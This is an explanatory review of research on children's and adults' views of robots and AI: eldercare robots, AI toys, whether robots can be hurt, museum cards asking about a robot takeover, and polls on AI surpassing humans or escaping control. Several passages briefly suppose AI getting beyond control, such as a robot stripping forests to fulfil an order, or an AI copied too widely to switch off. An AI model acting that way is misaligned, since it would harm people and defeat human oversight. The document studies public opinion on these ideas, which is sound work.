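Most children in a Norwegian study also thought robots could help old people, though fewer accepted them for their own grandparents. At science fairs, a team led by Roger Søraa of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology showed children aged 6 to 13 several robots. Pepper is a talking humanoid about 120 cm tall. Tessa is a flowerpot with eyes that reminds people with dementia to eat or take part in activities. According to Norwegian SciTech News' *Children think robots can help the elderly*, 76% of the children agreed that Pepper could help the elderly,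 but only 60% accepted it for their own grandparents. For Tessa the figures were 97% and 86%.

Most children accepted both robots for their own grandparents, although people sometimes retell this finding as children wanting robots only for other people's grandparents. Acceptance was lower for their own grandparents than for other people's, by 16 percentage points for Pepper and 11 for Tessa, and that difference needs explaining.

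Søraa's explanation is that the children saw their grandparents, some of whom may have been under 50, as too fit to need a robot. One child thought a robot would suit a great-grandfather who was forgetful and lived alone. Another would have given one to a forgetful grandmother but not to a grandparent who was unsure about technology. These children were considering whether a robot would suit a particular person, which is more practical than trying to protect a loved one from machines.

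The wording may account for part of the drop. One statement was that the robot could *help* the elderly in their daily lives, and the other was that it could *take care of* the child's grandparents, which is a much bigger job. A child might well agree that Pepper could help their grandparents but doubt that it could take care of them, and this would appear in the results as a difference between grandparents and other elderly people.

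About 20% of the children disagreed that Pepper could take care of their grandparents, but fear explains little of this doubt. Only 8% agreed that Pepper was scary, so at least one child in ten doubted Pepper without finding it frightening. They had other reasons for doubt, since the noise and lighting in the tent repeatedly disrupted the robot. It froze in conversation, and its guesses of visitors' ages were sometimes wrong by decades.

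The figures also cannot show that children prefer a flowerpot-shaped robot like Tessa to a humanoid like Pepper. The team showed Pepper in 2017 and Tessa in 2019, to different children, and only 30 people answered the survey about Tessa. The children who met Tessa also had more time with the robot, and it mostly worked.

Adults may want humans to do some jobs that children would let robots do. Burdett, Ikari and Nakawake (2022), in *British Children's and Adults' Perceptions of Robots*, found that British adults would rather have a human than a robot pray for them, but children may not share this preference. People may value a prayer, like a dog walk, partly because of who is doing it.

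### Kind helpers, seldom clever ones

In the studies so far, adults chose the robot, but for *If My Toy Could Talk*, children aged 7 to 9 at five American summer schools brought in a toy of their own and designed an AI version of it. They typed in its job, personality and rules, and a language model spoke as the toy. Nearly half of the toys were stuffed animals or other creatures, such as plush bears and dragons, and the rest included vehicles, a guitar and a tennis ball.

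The researchers could analyse 71 designs. They sorted the jobs as follows.

| Job | Designs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Helping and caring | 29 (41%) | Cleaning, homework, protecting people |
| Company and comfort | 16 (23%) | Calming someone down, making people happy |
| Play and adventure | 16 (23%) | Racing, drawing together, playing music |
| Fantastic powers | 8 (11%) | Flying, freezing time |
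| Unclear | 2 (3%) | |

Helping was the most common purpose, but the form included the question "What is your toy's job or special purpose?", so even a child who mainly wanted a toy dragon to be a dragon had to give it a job or purpose. Even so, most of the children chose something other than chores or care, and some of the helpers were protectors or tutors.

In 68% of the designs, children described the toy's personality with words such as kind, friendly or caring, and in 41% they used words such as funny or silly. They seldom stressed intelligence, knowledge or efficiency. The lists of suggested words they could pick from while planning their toys may have influenced them, and they may also have assumed that an AI toy is clever. Still, many children in earlier studies thought machines were smarter than people, and a child can evidently believe this without caring much about intelligence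 when choosing a companion.

Once the children could talk to the toys, they cared what the toys knew, apparently more than the design forms suggested. About 61% of their messages tested the toy in some way, and its knowledge and identity were among the things they tested most. Some of this testing was schoolwork, because the teachers had set test questions about *The Very Hungry Caterpillar*.

The children's rules for the toys were mostly about manners. In 58% of the designs the toy must not swear, bully or be mean, and in 38% it must not hurt anyone, physically or emotionally. Seven-year-olds hear these rules every day at school, and the rules apply to classmates as much as to servants. A rule against hitting is therefore weak evidence that a child expects the toy to hit anyone. The rules also don't require obedience, since a toy could politely refuse to tidy the bedroom without breaking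 any of them.

### What a robot is owed

If a robot works for people, do people owe it anything in return? Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom approached this question in *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots* by asking whether it is wrong to hurt a robot. Something has moral standing if it matters for its own sake, so that harming it is wrong even if nobody else minds.

In the first experiment, 116 children aged 4 to 13 heard a story in which a boy pushed a character named Drew to the ground and called Drew a mean name. Depending on the child, Drew was a boy, a robot or a toy bear. The children said whether this had hurt Drew and what Drew could think and feel. Answers ranged from 0 ("no") to 3 ("a lot"). In the second experiment, 156 American adults answered the same questions online.

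| Average score | Boy | Robot | Toy bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children: Drew can plan, remember and so on | 2.26 | 2.19 | 0.90 |
| Children: Drew can feel fear, hunger and so on | 2.50 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| Children: it hurt Drew | 2.78 | 2.40 | 2.04 |
| Adults: Drew can plan, remember and so on | 2.49 | 1.79 | 0.35 |
| Adults: Drew can feel fear, hunger and so on | 2.63 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Adults: it hurt Drew | 2.27 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

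Adults thought the robot could think a good deal but feel almost nothing, and that it suffered about as little as the bear, but children thought it suffered nearly as much as the boy. Children also wanted the attacker punished about as severely for hurting the robot as for hurting the boy, and less severely for hurting the bear.

Some of the children's sympathy for the robot may have been make-believe, since they also gave the bear a 2.04. Many of them seem to have been saying that a stuffed toy is hurt when someone pushes it over, which children often say in games. When the researchers counted only yes and no answers, ignoring degree, the children did not reliably distinguish the boy, the robot and the bear on either harm or punishment.

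To test whether children would give something up out of sympathy, Reinecke and colleagues gave four tokens, exchangeable for a prize, to each of 151 children aged 5 to 10. With each of four characters in turn (a boy, a bear, a robot and a rock), a child could keep the tokens or give some away. Children gave the robot about as much as they gave the boy or the bear. They gave the rock significantly less than the boy and the robot, though some children gave it tokens too. An experimenter was watching, which may have made the children more generous.

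Age made a consistent difference. In another experiment, with 148 children of the same ages, the older ones were more inclined to say that pushing or insulting a robot was acceptable, compared with doing the same to a boy. They also gave the robot fewer tokens, relative to the boy, and thought it felt less. Children's beliefs about whether a character could feel predicted their views on hurting it better than their beliefs about whether it could tell right from wrong or control itself. Older children in these experiments were more likely to think that a robot could be clever without being able to feel hurt.

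But children may also come to treat robots well for reasons other than believing they have feelings. *A child-robot theater afterschool program* followed schoolchildren through nine weeks of putting on plays with robots. Afterwards, the children credited robots with less sensation, awareness and ability to act for themselves than before. Yet in interviews they went from describing robots as things that follow commands to describing them as needing respect and care. The children may have come to treat the robots as fellow performers or as delicate equipment, or they may have picked up how the adults talked about them.

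None of this settles what a robot servant is owed, because Drew the robot has no job. A child can object to pushing a robot over and still expect it to fold the laundry, just as most people think it wrong to hit a cleaner but fine to employ one. The argument over *R.U.R.* is about whether anyone may force a being with a mind to work. To learn what a child thinks about that, researchers would also have to ask whether the robot may say no, whether it should get time off, and whether its owner may sell it.

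### Obedience and revolt

In fiction, robots that rebel often start out obedient. If children have absorbed this plot, those who most want robots to obey should also be the most afraid that robots will stop obeying.

The closest evidence comes from *It's kind of weird talking to a sphere* (2024), by Gail Collyer-Hoar and the three researchers behind the dog-walking study. They showed 36 children aged 9 to 11 pictures of three robots: the human-like Gilo, the rabbit-like Miro and a ball called Sphero. The children rated stories in which a child read with a robot, played football with it or told it about a problem. They then discussed the stories in groups.

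Lancaster University, where Collyer-Hoar and Rubegni work, reports that the children thought Gilo was more intelligent and better at physical tasks. Some also said they would be scared of Gilo becoming violent or "turning on them". They saw Sphero as knowledgeable but less trustworthy, and Miro as friendly but less intelligent.

The children did attach both hopes and fears to Gilo, but it was also the only one of these robots with a body like a person's. Sphero's knowledge made children unsure about confiding in it, but not afraid that it would fight, which is sensible because a ball can do little harm. The children seem to have feared what a strong, clever, human-shaped robot could do to them. Nothing in these answers suggests that they feared it because it had been made to serve, and football and reading are not much like servitude anyway. The fears also came up in group discussion, where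 one child's remark about a robot turning violent can easily prompt another.

Younger children may not connect having a mind with being dangerous. WOSU (2017) described an experiment in which children watched videos of robots and said how creepy they were. Children under nine, unlike adults, did not find even very human-like robots creepy. Reinecke and colleagues add, from related research, that before about that age, children who think robots have more of a mind are less likely to find them creepy. In the uprising story, the trouble starts when the machine gets a mind of its own, but a six-year-old may think a mind is what makes a robot good company.

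Children may become warier of robots as they get older. Burdett and colleagues found that children aged 4 to 8 were more likely than older children and adults to see robots as kind and helpful. Together with the experiments on Drew, this suggests that as children grow up they expect less kindness from robots and feel they owe them less. This would fit a view of robots as tools that need watching. But the two trends come from different children in different countries, and neither study shows that the same children lose both sympathy and trust.

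The fears children have described about their helpers are mostly about the effects of relying on them, rather than about rebellion. The fifth-graders who wanted AI to do their homework worried about becoming lazy, ignorant or expelled, and in their stories the machine does exactly as it is told. Cave and Dihal pair the hope for ease with the fear of obsolescence, and the hope for dominance with the fear of uprising. The fifth-graders' stories are closer to the first pair. Very few of the preschoolers who learned with PopBots rejected the idea that robots always follow rules, but they were not asked whether they found this comforting or whether it might one day stop being true.

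No one therefore seems to have measured whether children who want robots to obey are also more likely to fear that they will revolt. Researchers could test this by asking each child whether a robot must always do as it is told and, separately, whether it might ever turn on its owner. To find out whether the idea of servitude produces the fear, they could introduce the same robot to half the children as a servant and to the other half as a friend, then ask all of them what it might do if it got angry.

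## Museum visitors ask whether robots will take over the world

In most of the studies so far, adults chose the questions and children answered them. In 2019, visitors to Questacon, Australia's national science and technology centre, wrote questions of their own at an exhibition called *Born or Built? Our Robotic Future*. Staff left blank cards and pencils under the words "Do you have a question?", and visitors pinned their cards to a wall. They most often asked, "will robots take over the world?"

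Bilgin, Kerruish and colleagues (2022), in *Born or Built?*, analysed 10,037 cards from June to October 2019. They counted 46% as valid, meaning the card asked about robots, AI or another future technology. The rest were off-topic (17%), silly or provocative (17%), or doodles, signatures and scribbles (20%). Questacon intended the wall to get visitors thinking and talking, and staff noticed only later that the cards might be worth studying.

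The wall also had a voting screen. Each morning a staff member picked a card whose question had two possible answers, such as yes or no, and visitors voted on it during the day.

### What 278 cards amount to

The takeover question was the most common, appearing on 278 cards, ahead of "how do you make a robot?" with 190 and "how do robots work?" with 100. It made up 6.0% of the 4,658 valid questions, though other cards may have raised the idea in different words. Bilgin and colleagues estimate that 83,250 people stopped at the exhibit during the study, so roughly one in 300 wrote the takeover question.

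The paper reports that 6.9% of questions were about a takeover, but the share would be 6.0% of the 4,658 valid questions it reports. Its percentages make sense only if the total was about 4,030, and Bilgin and colleagues do not explain the difference of about 630. They may have used the wrong total. The nine counts in their list of the most common themes add up to exactly 4,658, but some cards belonged to more than one theme, so this sum counts them more than once. If it was mistaken for the number of valid questions, the true total would be about 4,030 and 6.9% would be right. Takeover questions are a small minority on either figure.

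Bilgin and colleagues also write that 22.1% of visitors asked whether robots threaten humanity or would take over the world. They added the shares for two themes, "threat to humanity" (12.6% of questions) and "take over the world" (9.5%). But they give "Will robots take over the world?" as an example of both, so some cards may have been counted twice. If every takeover card counted towards both themes, the combined share would be only 12.6%, so the true share is between 12.6% and 22.1%. These are shares of questions, not visitors, since one visitor could write several cards.

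### What else was on the wall

The nine most common themes were as follows. The last column shows how many differently worded questions each theme contained.

| Theme | Example | Cards | Different questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a robot | How do robots work? | 1,097 (27.2%) | 339 |
| Copying human actions | Can robots dance? | 721 (17.9%) | 366 |
| Decisions about robots | Should robots have rights? | 612 (15.2%) | 253 |
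| Robots' place in society | Should robots live with human families? | 568 (14.1%) | 283 |
| Threat to humanity | Will robots harm humans? | 509 (12.6%) | 93 |
| Taking over the world | Could robots take over the world? | 383 (9.5%) | 21 |
| What robots will replace | Will robots replace teachers? | 309 (7.7%) | 127 |
| Robot feelings | Can a robot have a personality? | 242 (6.0%) | 88 |
| Visitors' opinions | Would you trust a robot? | 217 (5.4%) | 88 |

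Questions about how robots work were more than twice as common as questions about threats. Questions about servitude, or how robots might benefit people, were rarer than either, at 165 cards (4.1%). One example was "Will robots do my chores?" Some visitors asked about harm to robots instead, with questions such as "can a robot be hurt?" and "is it good to kill robots?"

The word "robot" or "robots" appeared in 90.9% of the questions and "AI" in 2.4%. Bilgin and colleagues suggest that people see robots in books and films but often use AI without noticing it. They add that the exhibition's robots were easy to see, while much of its AI was hidden inside screens. The word "Robotic" in the exhibition's title probably also encouraged questions about robots. The Seattle children who explained how AI solves puzzles hardly mentioned robots, so the answers depend a good deal on the prompt. The cards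 also predate ChatGPT, and a similar wall today might well attract more questions about AI.

Bilgin and colleagues draw bolder conclusions from the words "should", which appeared in 785 questions (19.5%), and "will", which appeared in 780. They take "should" as a sign that visitors felt they had a choice about the future of robots, and "will" as a sign that they thought it inevitable. They write that half of the responses showed awareness of this choice, which was one of the exhibition's main messages, but that figure counts only the questions that used either word.

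The pronouns are also hard to interpret. Only 1.4% of questions contained "I", "me" or "my", while 16.7% contained words such as "you" or "they". Bilgin and colleagues wonder whether Australians are unaware that new technology will affect them personally, or unwilling to accept it. However, 190 of the 570 questions containing "you" were "how do you make a robot?", where "you" means people in general.

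### Guessing age from handwriting

The cards were anonymous, so Bilgin and colleagues had to guess which ones children had written. They attributed neat, evenly spaced handwriting to adults and less organised handwriting to children. They call the method unsatisfactory because a twelve-year-old may write like an adult. Adults who wrote in a hurry may also have been mistaken for children. If the sorters could read the cards, the content may have influenced them too. A question about sneezing might have seemed more childish than one about surgeons in the same handwriting.

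With that caution, the cards attributed to children often asked whether robots could sneeze, hug, dance or play as friends. Those attributed to adults more often asked which household chores robots could do and which professions they would replace. Bilgin and colleagues see anthropomorphism in the children's questions. But a child who asks whether a robot can sneeze doesn't necessarily think it can, and may be trying to find out how far robots resemble people.

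The paper gives no figures for either group and does not report which of them asked about takeover more often, so the 278 cards should not be cited as evidence of what children fear. Very young children are also mostly missing from the count, because staff encouraged those who could not write to draw a picture, and drawings went into the doodle pile. Questacon's *Born or Built?*, a page for museums that want to hire the exhibition, recommends it for ages 8 and up.

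The visitors were also not representative of Australia's population, since most had chosen to visit a science centre. About 30% came in school groups and had less choice about going.

### Films, the exhibition or the wall

Bilgin and colleagues argue that the takeover question echoes the robot revolts of Western film and television. The resemblance is obvious, and stories can prompt such questions, but the researchers did not ask visitors what they had watched. Testing the link would require measuring both people's exposure to films and their beliefs.

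A few cards refer to fiction or games, such as "will Shrek robot be real?" and "can robots play Minecraft?" They show that these visitors had films and games in mind, but not that films had given them the idea of a robot uprising.

An error in the paper weakens another part of its argument about films. Bilgin and colleagues suggest that caring robots, such as those in *WALL-E* and *Big Hero 6*, have broadened people's ideas. As evidence, they say "will robots have feelings?" and "will robots replace human jobs?" were the second and third most common questions. But in their own counts, "Do robots have feelings?" came fifth, with 80 cards, and "will robots replace human jobs?" came tenth, with 32. Combining different wordings doesn't resolve the discrepancy, because the word "feelings" appeared in only 178 questions, fewer than the 190 that asked how to make a robot. Later in the same discussion,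 they instead rank "how do you make a robot?" third.

The next most common questions, about making robots and how they work, are more likely to have come from the exhibition than from a film plot. Beck (2021), who managed exhibition concepts at Questacon and is also one of the paper's authors, writes in *A Question of the Future* that the exhibition deliberately had "almost no informational content", because facts about new technology go out of date quickly. Visitors who had spent an hour among robots with few explanations had good reason to ask how they worked.

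Bilgin and colleagues acknowledge that the exhibition, which presented humans and machines as becoming more alike, may also have prompted the takeover question. Questacon's *Could you be friends with a robot?* (2019), which announced the opening, invited visitors to find the robotic face that made them most uncomfortable and to consider whether a robot is responsible for its actions. The exhibition was still touring in 2026, and Queensland Museum's *5 ‘must-sees’ at Born or Built?* (2026) describes an exhibit titled "Who's really in control?" Visitors steer a robot through a maze and consider whose fault it is if it goes the wrong way. These exhibits make it easy to think about control, though none of them depicts an uprising.

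British schoolchildren have asked about a robot takeover without visiting the exhibition. In March 2017, 490 pupils logged in to an online event where they could question six engineers who worked with robots. According to I'm Engineer's *Robotics Zone Report* (2017), they submitted 1,090 questions, including some about whether robots might rebel and take over the world. The organisers called such questions "clearly influenced by science fiction" but, like Questacon, had not tested this. According to I'm Scientist's *Questions with the keyword 'robot'*, a pupil also asked five scientists about a takeover in an event that was about lasers, not robots.

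Pupils do not always raise the subject so readily. I'm Engineer's *Robotics Zone M16 Report* (2016) covers a similar event a year earlier, with 440 pupils, and does not list takeover among the popular topics. One pupil asked whether robots more intelligent than humans could create robots more intelligent than themselves. This question concerns machine superiority and leaves open who would be in control. The engineers in 2016 included people who worked on underwater robots, a Mars rover and a bakery, while two of the 2017 engineers studied humanoid or household robots. This difference may have affected what pupils asked, but two events are too few to tell.

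Visitors at Questacon may also have copied one another, since they could read the cards already on the wall. In Chapter 6 of *The Participatory Museum*, Nina Simon observes that people who write on museum comment boards take cues from the length and tone of the notes on display. The 383 takeover cards were repetitive, with only 21 different questions, or about 18 cards per question. The theme about copying human actions had about two cards per question.

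There is some evidence against widespread copying. Howard (2018), in *Talk-Back Boards and Text Mining*, examined 3,227 sticky notes from a museum in Gettysburg, Pennsylvania, and found that only 5.4% clearly responded to another note, for instance with an arrow. Most visitors there seem to have written independently. But Howard counted visible replies, so this figure would miss visitors who copied a question from a nearby card without marking it. Questacon could have tested for copying by having visitors drop their cards into a closed box on some days and comparing their questions with those from other days.

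Visitors may also have asked the same question because they already knew the phrase. "Will robots take over the world?" is the headline of the University of Cambridge's *We ask the experts*, in which three specialists answer questions about robots, and part of the title of a children's non-fiction book by Clive Gifford. A visitor could have picked up the words from either one without having seen a film about robots. Films may still have influenced the phrase indirectly, and the Pakistani newspaper Dawn opens its review of Gifford's book by reminding readers of *The Terminator*.

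### Asking and believing

Knowing where the question came from would not show what the visitors believed. Someone who writes "will robots take over the world?" may be frightened, or curious, or hoping to hear that the answer is no. The question also suits a voting screen, so visitors who wanted to see their card displayed had a reason to write something with a yes-or-no answer. Drawing on research into Soviet exhibitions, Macdonald (2005) recommends in *Accessing audiences* that entries in museum visitor books be read as a kind of performance, because nobody can check whether they are sincere. A child who wrote a card to show off to classmates at the wall would also be performing.

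Bilgin and colleagues sometimes treat questions as opinions. They write that adults agreed robots would replace occupations and differed only about which ones. But a visitor can write "will robots replace human jobs?" without having a view on the answer, and visitors asked "*should* robots replace human jobs?" slightly more often.

In 2016 a British pupil asked scientists *when* robots would take over, which assumes that they will. The physicist Scott Lawrie did not dismiss the idea in his reply, in I'm Scientist's *When do you think robots will take over the world ??* (2016). He described a robot told to make pencils that runs out of wood and cuts down all the trees to make more. The danger in his example comes from a robot following instructions rather than rebelling.

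Most of the engineers who answered the same question in I'm Engineer's *Do you think robots will ever take over the world?* (2017) were reassuring, but some of their reasons were weak. Siobhan Duncan doubted that people could build robots cleverer than their designers, and Katie Pavey thought robots were only as clever as their programmers. But a year earlier, the program AlphaGo had beaten one of the world's best players at the board game Go, which its programmers could not have done themselves. This removes one reason for thinking a takeover impossible, though it does not make one likely. Iulia Motoc argued that robots which always kept Asimov's laws in mind would never take over, but those laws come from science fiction.

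Questacon had a way to find out what its visitors thought about a robot takeover, because staff chose questions of this kind for the daily vote. Bilgin and colleagues do not report whether staff ever put the takeover question on the screen, or how any of the votes turned out.

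## Polls asking adults whether machines will surpass human intelligence

Pollsters write the questions and count people's answers, whereas Questacon's visitors wrote the questions and nobody recorded their answers. Most of the polls in this section come from YouGov, a British firm that surveys people who have signed up to its online panel. It adjusts the results so that the sample matches the population in characteristics such as age, sex, education and past voting. This can't fully correct for the absence of people who would never join an online panel, some of whom presumably have little to do with AI.

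A poll of about 1,000 people has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so a small change between two polls may be due to chance. The wording of a question can change the result by far more.

### A twice-yearly question about robots

Few pollsters have asked the same question about AI for years on end. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) describes two regular YouGov surveys as among the few sources that show how opinion changes. One of them, YouGov's *Robot intelligence*, goes to between 1,001 and 1,085 American adults twice a year and asks which of several statements they agree with most. Our World in Data's *Robots smarter than humans now* (2026) lists the possible answers:

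- "Most robots have already developed higher levels of intelligence than humans"
- In the future, robots "will be able to develop higher levels of intelligence than humans"
- Robots "will never be able to" do so
- None of these
- Don't know

YouGov first asked adults whether machines will surpass human intelligence on 7 January 2021, and had asked eleven times by the end of 2025. The first four polls came before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so the series covers the years when most people first talked to a capable chatbot.

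The format's big advantage is that a respondent who tends to agree with everything can't agree with both "will" and "never", and someone without an opinion can say so. Its weakness is the phrase "most robots". Most of the world's robots are things like factory arms and vacuum cleaners, so a person who thinks the best chatbots are cleverer than nearly everyone should still reject the first statement. That person would probably choose the second, as would someone who expects clever robots in 2500. People could therefore become much more impressed by AI without any change in the results.

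Comparisons between age groups also require caution. About a fifth of American adults are under 30, or roughly 200 people in each wave. A sample that small has a margin of error of about seven points, so one wave cannot show whether young adults have changed their minds.

The British version, YouGov's *How intelligent Brits think robots are*, has about 2,000 respondents per wave. *How intelligent do Brits think robots are* (2023), from the news site TruePublica, summarises one wave. Half of the British public thought robots would be able to develop higher levels of intelligence in the future, 19% thought they would not, and 18% did not know. According to TruePublica, the remaining 13% thought neither applied. If the British list includes the "already" statement, as the American one does, some of that 13% may have believed that robots had overtaken humans.

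In the earlier British survey by Cave and colleagues, only 30% thought computers were likely to become more powerful than humans. Opinion may have shifted after ChatGPT's release, but the wording may also explain the lower figure, since "more powerful" is a more alarming phrase than "higher levels of intelligence".

### AI, computers and "a technology"

YouGov also asks Americans how likely it is that AI will "eventually become more intelligent than people". In March 2024, 44% of 1,073 adults thought this likely and another 14% said AI already was more intelligent. Two years later, in YouGov's *AI* (2026), 44% of 1,099 adults again thought it likely, but only 10% said it had already happened. In the 2026 poll, 27% thought it unlikely and 19% were not sure.

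AI improved greatly between the two polls, but the share of people who thought it had overtaken humans did not rise. The drop from 14% to 10% is close to what chance could produce, so it does not show that Americans became less impressed. They may have raised their standard for "more intelligent" as machines got better. The order of the questions may also have mattered. If YouGov asked them in the order it published them, respondents in 2026 had just compared AI with human professionals at 15 jobs, and for most jobs the most common view was that AI was worse.

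A few weeks earlier, YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026) asked 2,177 adults the same question about "a technology" instead of AI.

| More intelligent than people? | AI | A technology |
|---|---|---|
| It already is | 10% | 19% |
| Very likely | 20% | 24% |
| Somewhat likely | 24% | 22% |
| Not very likely | 13% | 15% |
| Not likely at all | 14% | 8% |
| Not sure | 19% | 12% |

Since AI is a technology, anyone who thinks AI is already more intelligent than people should say the same of "a technology". That explains why the second group would be at least as large as the first, but not why it was nearly twice the size. Some respondents may have been thinking of computers in general, which have always been better than people at arithmetic. YouGov has also reported that the share of Americans who believe *computers* are more intelligent than people has doubled since 2022. Depending on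 the question, a poll could show that belief in machine superiority is growing or that it isn't.

People who had ever worked in technology were about as likely as adults overall to tell YouGov that a technology was already more intelligent than people (20% against 19%), but somewhat more likely to expect this to happen eventually (54% against 46%).

Many adults distinguish intelligence from consciousness. In the spring 2026 poll, 40% said that some AI systems were already conscious or would probably or definitely become so, while 54% said AI was already more intelligent than people or was likely to be. At least 14% therefore accepted the claim about intelligence but not the one about consciousness. Older children made a similar distinction when they judged that Drew the robot could think but not feel much.

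### Never smarter, but out of control

In October 2025, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 American adults how likely five predictions about AI were to come true at some point in the future. The last four columns of the table show the total in each age group who called each prediction likely.

| Prediction | Very likely | Somewhat likely | Total | 18–29 | 30–44 | 45–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
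| AI will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence | 22% | 39% | 61% | 65% | 57% | 59% | 65% |
| AI will be able to do any intellectual task a human can | 22% | 42% | 64% | 61% | 64% | 67% | 61% |
| AI will be advanced enough to help solve problems such as cancer and climate change | 15% | 45% | 60% | 61% | 63% | 59% | 59% |
| AI will be too intellectually advanced for humans to control | 25% | 38% | 63% | 55% | 64% | 68% | 61% |
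| AI will destroy humanity | 20% | 34% | 53% | 45% | 58% | 59% | 47% |

Sixty-one percent of respondents thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced to control. Since only 39% called the first prediction unlikely, at least 24% must have thought both likely (63 − 39 = 24). Rounding could change this minimum by about a point, and the true overlap could be as high as 61%.

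Acquiescence may explain part of this result. Between 53% and 64% of respondents rated each of the five predictions likely, although the predictions range from curing cancer to the destruction of humanity. People who lean towards "likely" whatever the statement would produce this pattern, but so would people who expect AI to do a great deal of both good and harm. The first prediction also combines the claim that AI will continue to improve, which almost anyone can accept, with a second claim, and respondents who have just agreed with the first may not pay much attention to the second.

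YouGov's spring 2026 poll suggests how much the wording mattered. Five months earlier, 61% had called "never surpass" likely. When YouGov asked instead how likely AI was to become more intelligent than people, only 27% thought it unlikely, and adding everyone who was not sure would raise that to only 46%. The later poll covered only citizens, but this can hardly explain so large a gap.

"Somewhat likely" was the most common answer to all five predictions. Yahoo/YouGov did not offer "not sure" on this question, so people without a view had to choose a side or skip it, and very few skipped. When the same respondents could say "not sure" about whether AI would be good or bad for humanity, 13% did. Some of them probably chose "somewhat likely" here because it commits them to little. 22% thought it "very likely" that AI would never surpass humans and 25% that it would escape control, but these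 could be entirely different people.

The two answers can also be consistent. Someone might give AI a 60% chance of never surpassing humans and a 40% chance of getting out of control, and call both "somewhat likely", as people often do with a 40% chance of rain. The answers contradict each other only if the person thinks both predictions are more likely than not and that AI would have to surpass humans to escape control.

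Many people would reject that last assumption, because an AI could be too fast to supervise, or copied onto too many computers to switch off, without being especially clever. Respondents may also have taken "human intelligence" to include wisdom or an understanding of other people, and "intellectually advanced" more narrowly, as something like skill at breaking into computers. Answers to Yahoo/YouGov's question don't show which respondents reasoned in these ways and which simply agreed twice. A poll could distinguish them by asking half the sample whether AI *will* surpass human intelligence, and by asking some respondents to explain their answers.

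Unexpectedly, adults under 30 were the least likely to expect AI to escape control or destroy humanity, and those aged 45 to 64 were the most likely. However, Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 47% of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, compared with 39% of all adults. They may have had more immediate harms in mind, since Gallup also found that the share of them who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs had risen sharply.

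### How many people expect AI to destroy humanity

Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things, but is 'kill all humans'* (2025) reported that most Americans thought AI would one day destroy humanity. The headline overstated how sure they were. The 53% figure is accurate, but it combines people who called this outcome "somewhat likely" with the 20% who called it "very likely".

Jerry Hildenbrand, a columnist at Android Central, would have answered mostly as the majority did. Hildenbrand thinks machines are not intelligent at all and that programmers do all the thinking and learning, although the models do learn from data. Hildenbrand still thinks AI could bring humanity down, because scammers and propagandists will use it to deceive people on a huge scale. The column shows that someone can believe AI could destroy humanity without expecting it to outthink or rebel against anyone.

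Questions about concern give lower figures. In the spring of 2026, 45% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". People can be very concerned about something they consider unlikely, such as a house fire, so these answers do not show how probable they think extinction is.

The oldest of these surveys dates from 2018, when Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 American adults about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today better than the median human". Respondents chose one long-run outcome for humanity from a range, and 12% chose the worst, which mentioned possible extinction. The results are in *High-level machine intelligence*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation.

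| Date | Answer | Share of US adults |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | High-level machine intelligence would be extremely bad, possibly causing extinction | 12% |
| March 2024 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 39% |
| October 2025 | Likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| February–March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
| March–April 2026 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 45% |

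Only the March 2024 and spring 2026 polls asked the same question, so the table does not show a single trend. Concern rose by six points between those two polls, slightly more than chance would usually produce. The rise from 12% to 53% across the first three rows is little evidence of a change in opinion, because respondents in 2018 had to choose extinction over every milder outcome, while those in 2025 could call it likely along with other outcomes.

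The results for AI and for "a technology" are also somewhat inconsistent. The share of people worried that a technology will end the human race was four points lower than the share worried that AI will, even though anyone worried about AI should also worry about a technology. The gap is small enough to be chance, but naming AI may also remind people of particular dangers, including those they have seen in films.

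Adults also worry about threats older than AI. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,128 adults chose up to three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction. Nuclear war came first (55%), ahead of climate change (34%) and a pandemic (26%). A respondent could call destruction by AI somewhat likely and still leave it out of their top three. Pollsters who ask only about AI cannot tell whether people fear it more than other catastrophes or fear catastrophes in general.

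AI researchers were more hopeful than the public in the surveys that GovAI compares. On average, they gave high-level machine intelligence a 27% chance of being extremely good for humanity and a 9% chance of being extremely bad. The public's 12% is the share of people who chose extinction as their answer, while the researchers' 9% is an average of the probabilities they divided among the possible outcomes. A researcher could therefore assign 9% to extinction and still expect things to go well.

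### Smarter than a toddler, a professor or a president

In July 2026, YouGov asked 1,110 American adults whether AI could currently think better or worse than the average person. A third (33%) said better, 29% said worse and 25% said about the same. Three months earlier, only 10% had said that AI was already more intelligent than people. The earlier question did not specify which people. The July question set a lower standard, the average person, and had no "likely in the future" option for those who thought AI was nearly there.

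YouGov then changed which human it asked people to compare AI with. The margin in the next table is the share who said AI thinks better minus the share who said it thinks worse.

| AI compared with | Margin for AI |
|---|---|
| Average toddler | +45 |
| Average elementary school student | +40 |
| Joe Biden | +34 |
| Donald Trump | +33 |
| Average high school student | +27 |
| JD Vance | +24 |
| Kamala Harris | +23 |
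| Average Republican | +15 |
| Average Democrat | +13 |
| Barack Obama | +10 |
| Average person | +4 |
| Average computer programmer | +2 |
| Average college professor | +1 |
| Neil deGrasse Tyson, astrophysicist | −4 |

The margin over toddlers is surprisingly small. A 45-point difference means that at most about 72% said AI thinks better than a toddler. More than a quarter of Americans did not say so, even though AI can explain tax law and toddlers cannot read. Some were probably unsure. Others may believe that machines do not think at all, so even a toddler thinks better than they do. The Finnish researchers who corrected a pupil for writing that "robots can think" might have answered the same way.

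Americans rated professors hardly better against AI than they rated the average person. People who think AI is better than nearly everybody, or worse than nearly everybody, give the same answer to both questions. Only those who place AI somewhere between an average person and a professor give different answers, and there seem to be few of them. Most Americans with an opinion apparently see AI as either well above or well below human thinking, or think the question is too crude to separate a professor from anyone else.

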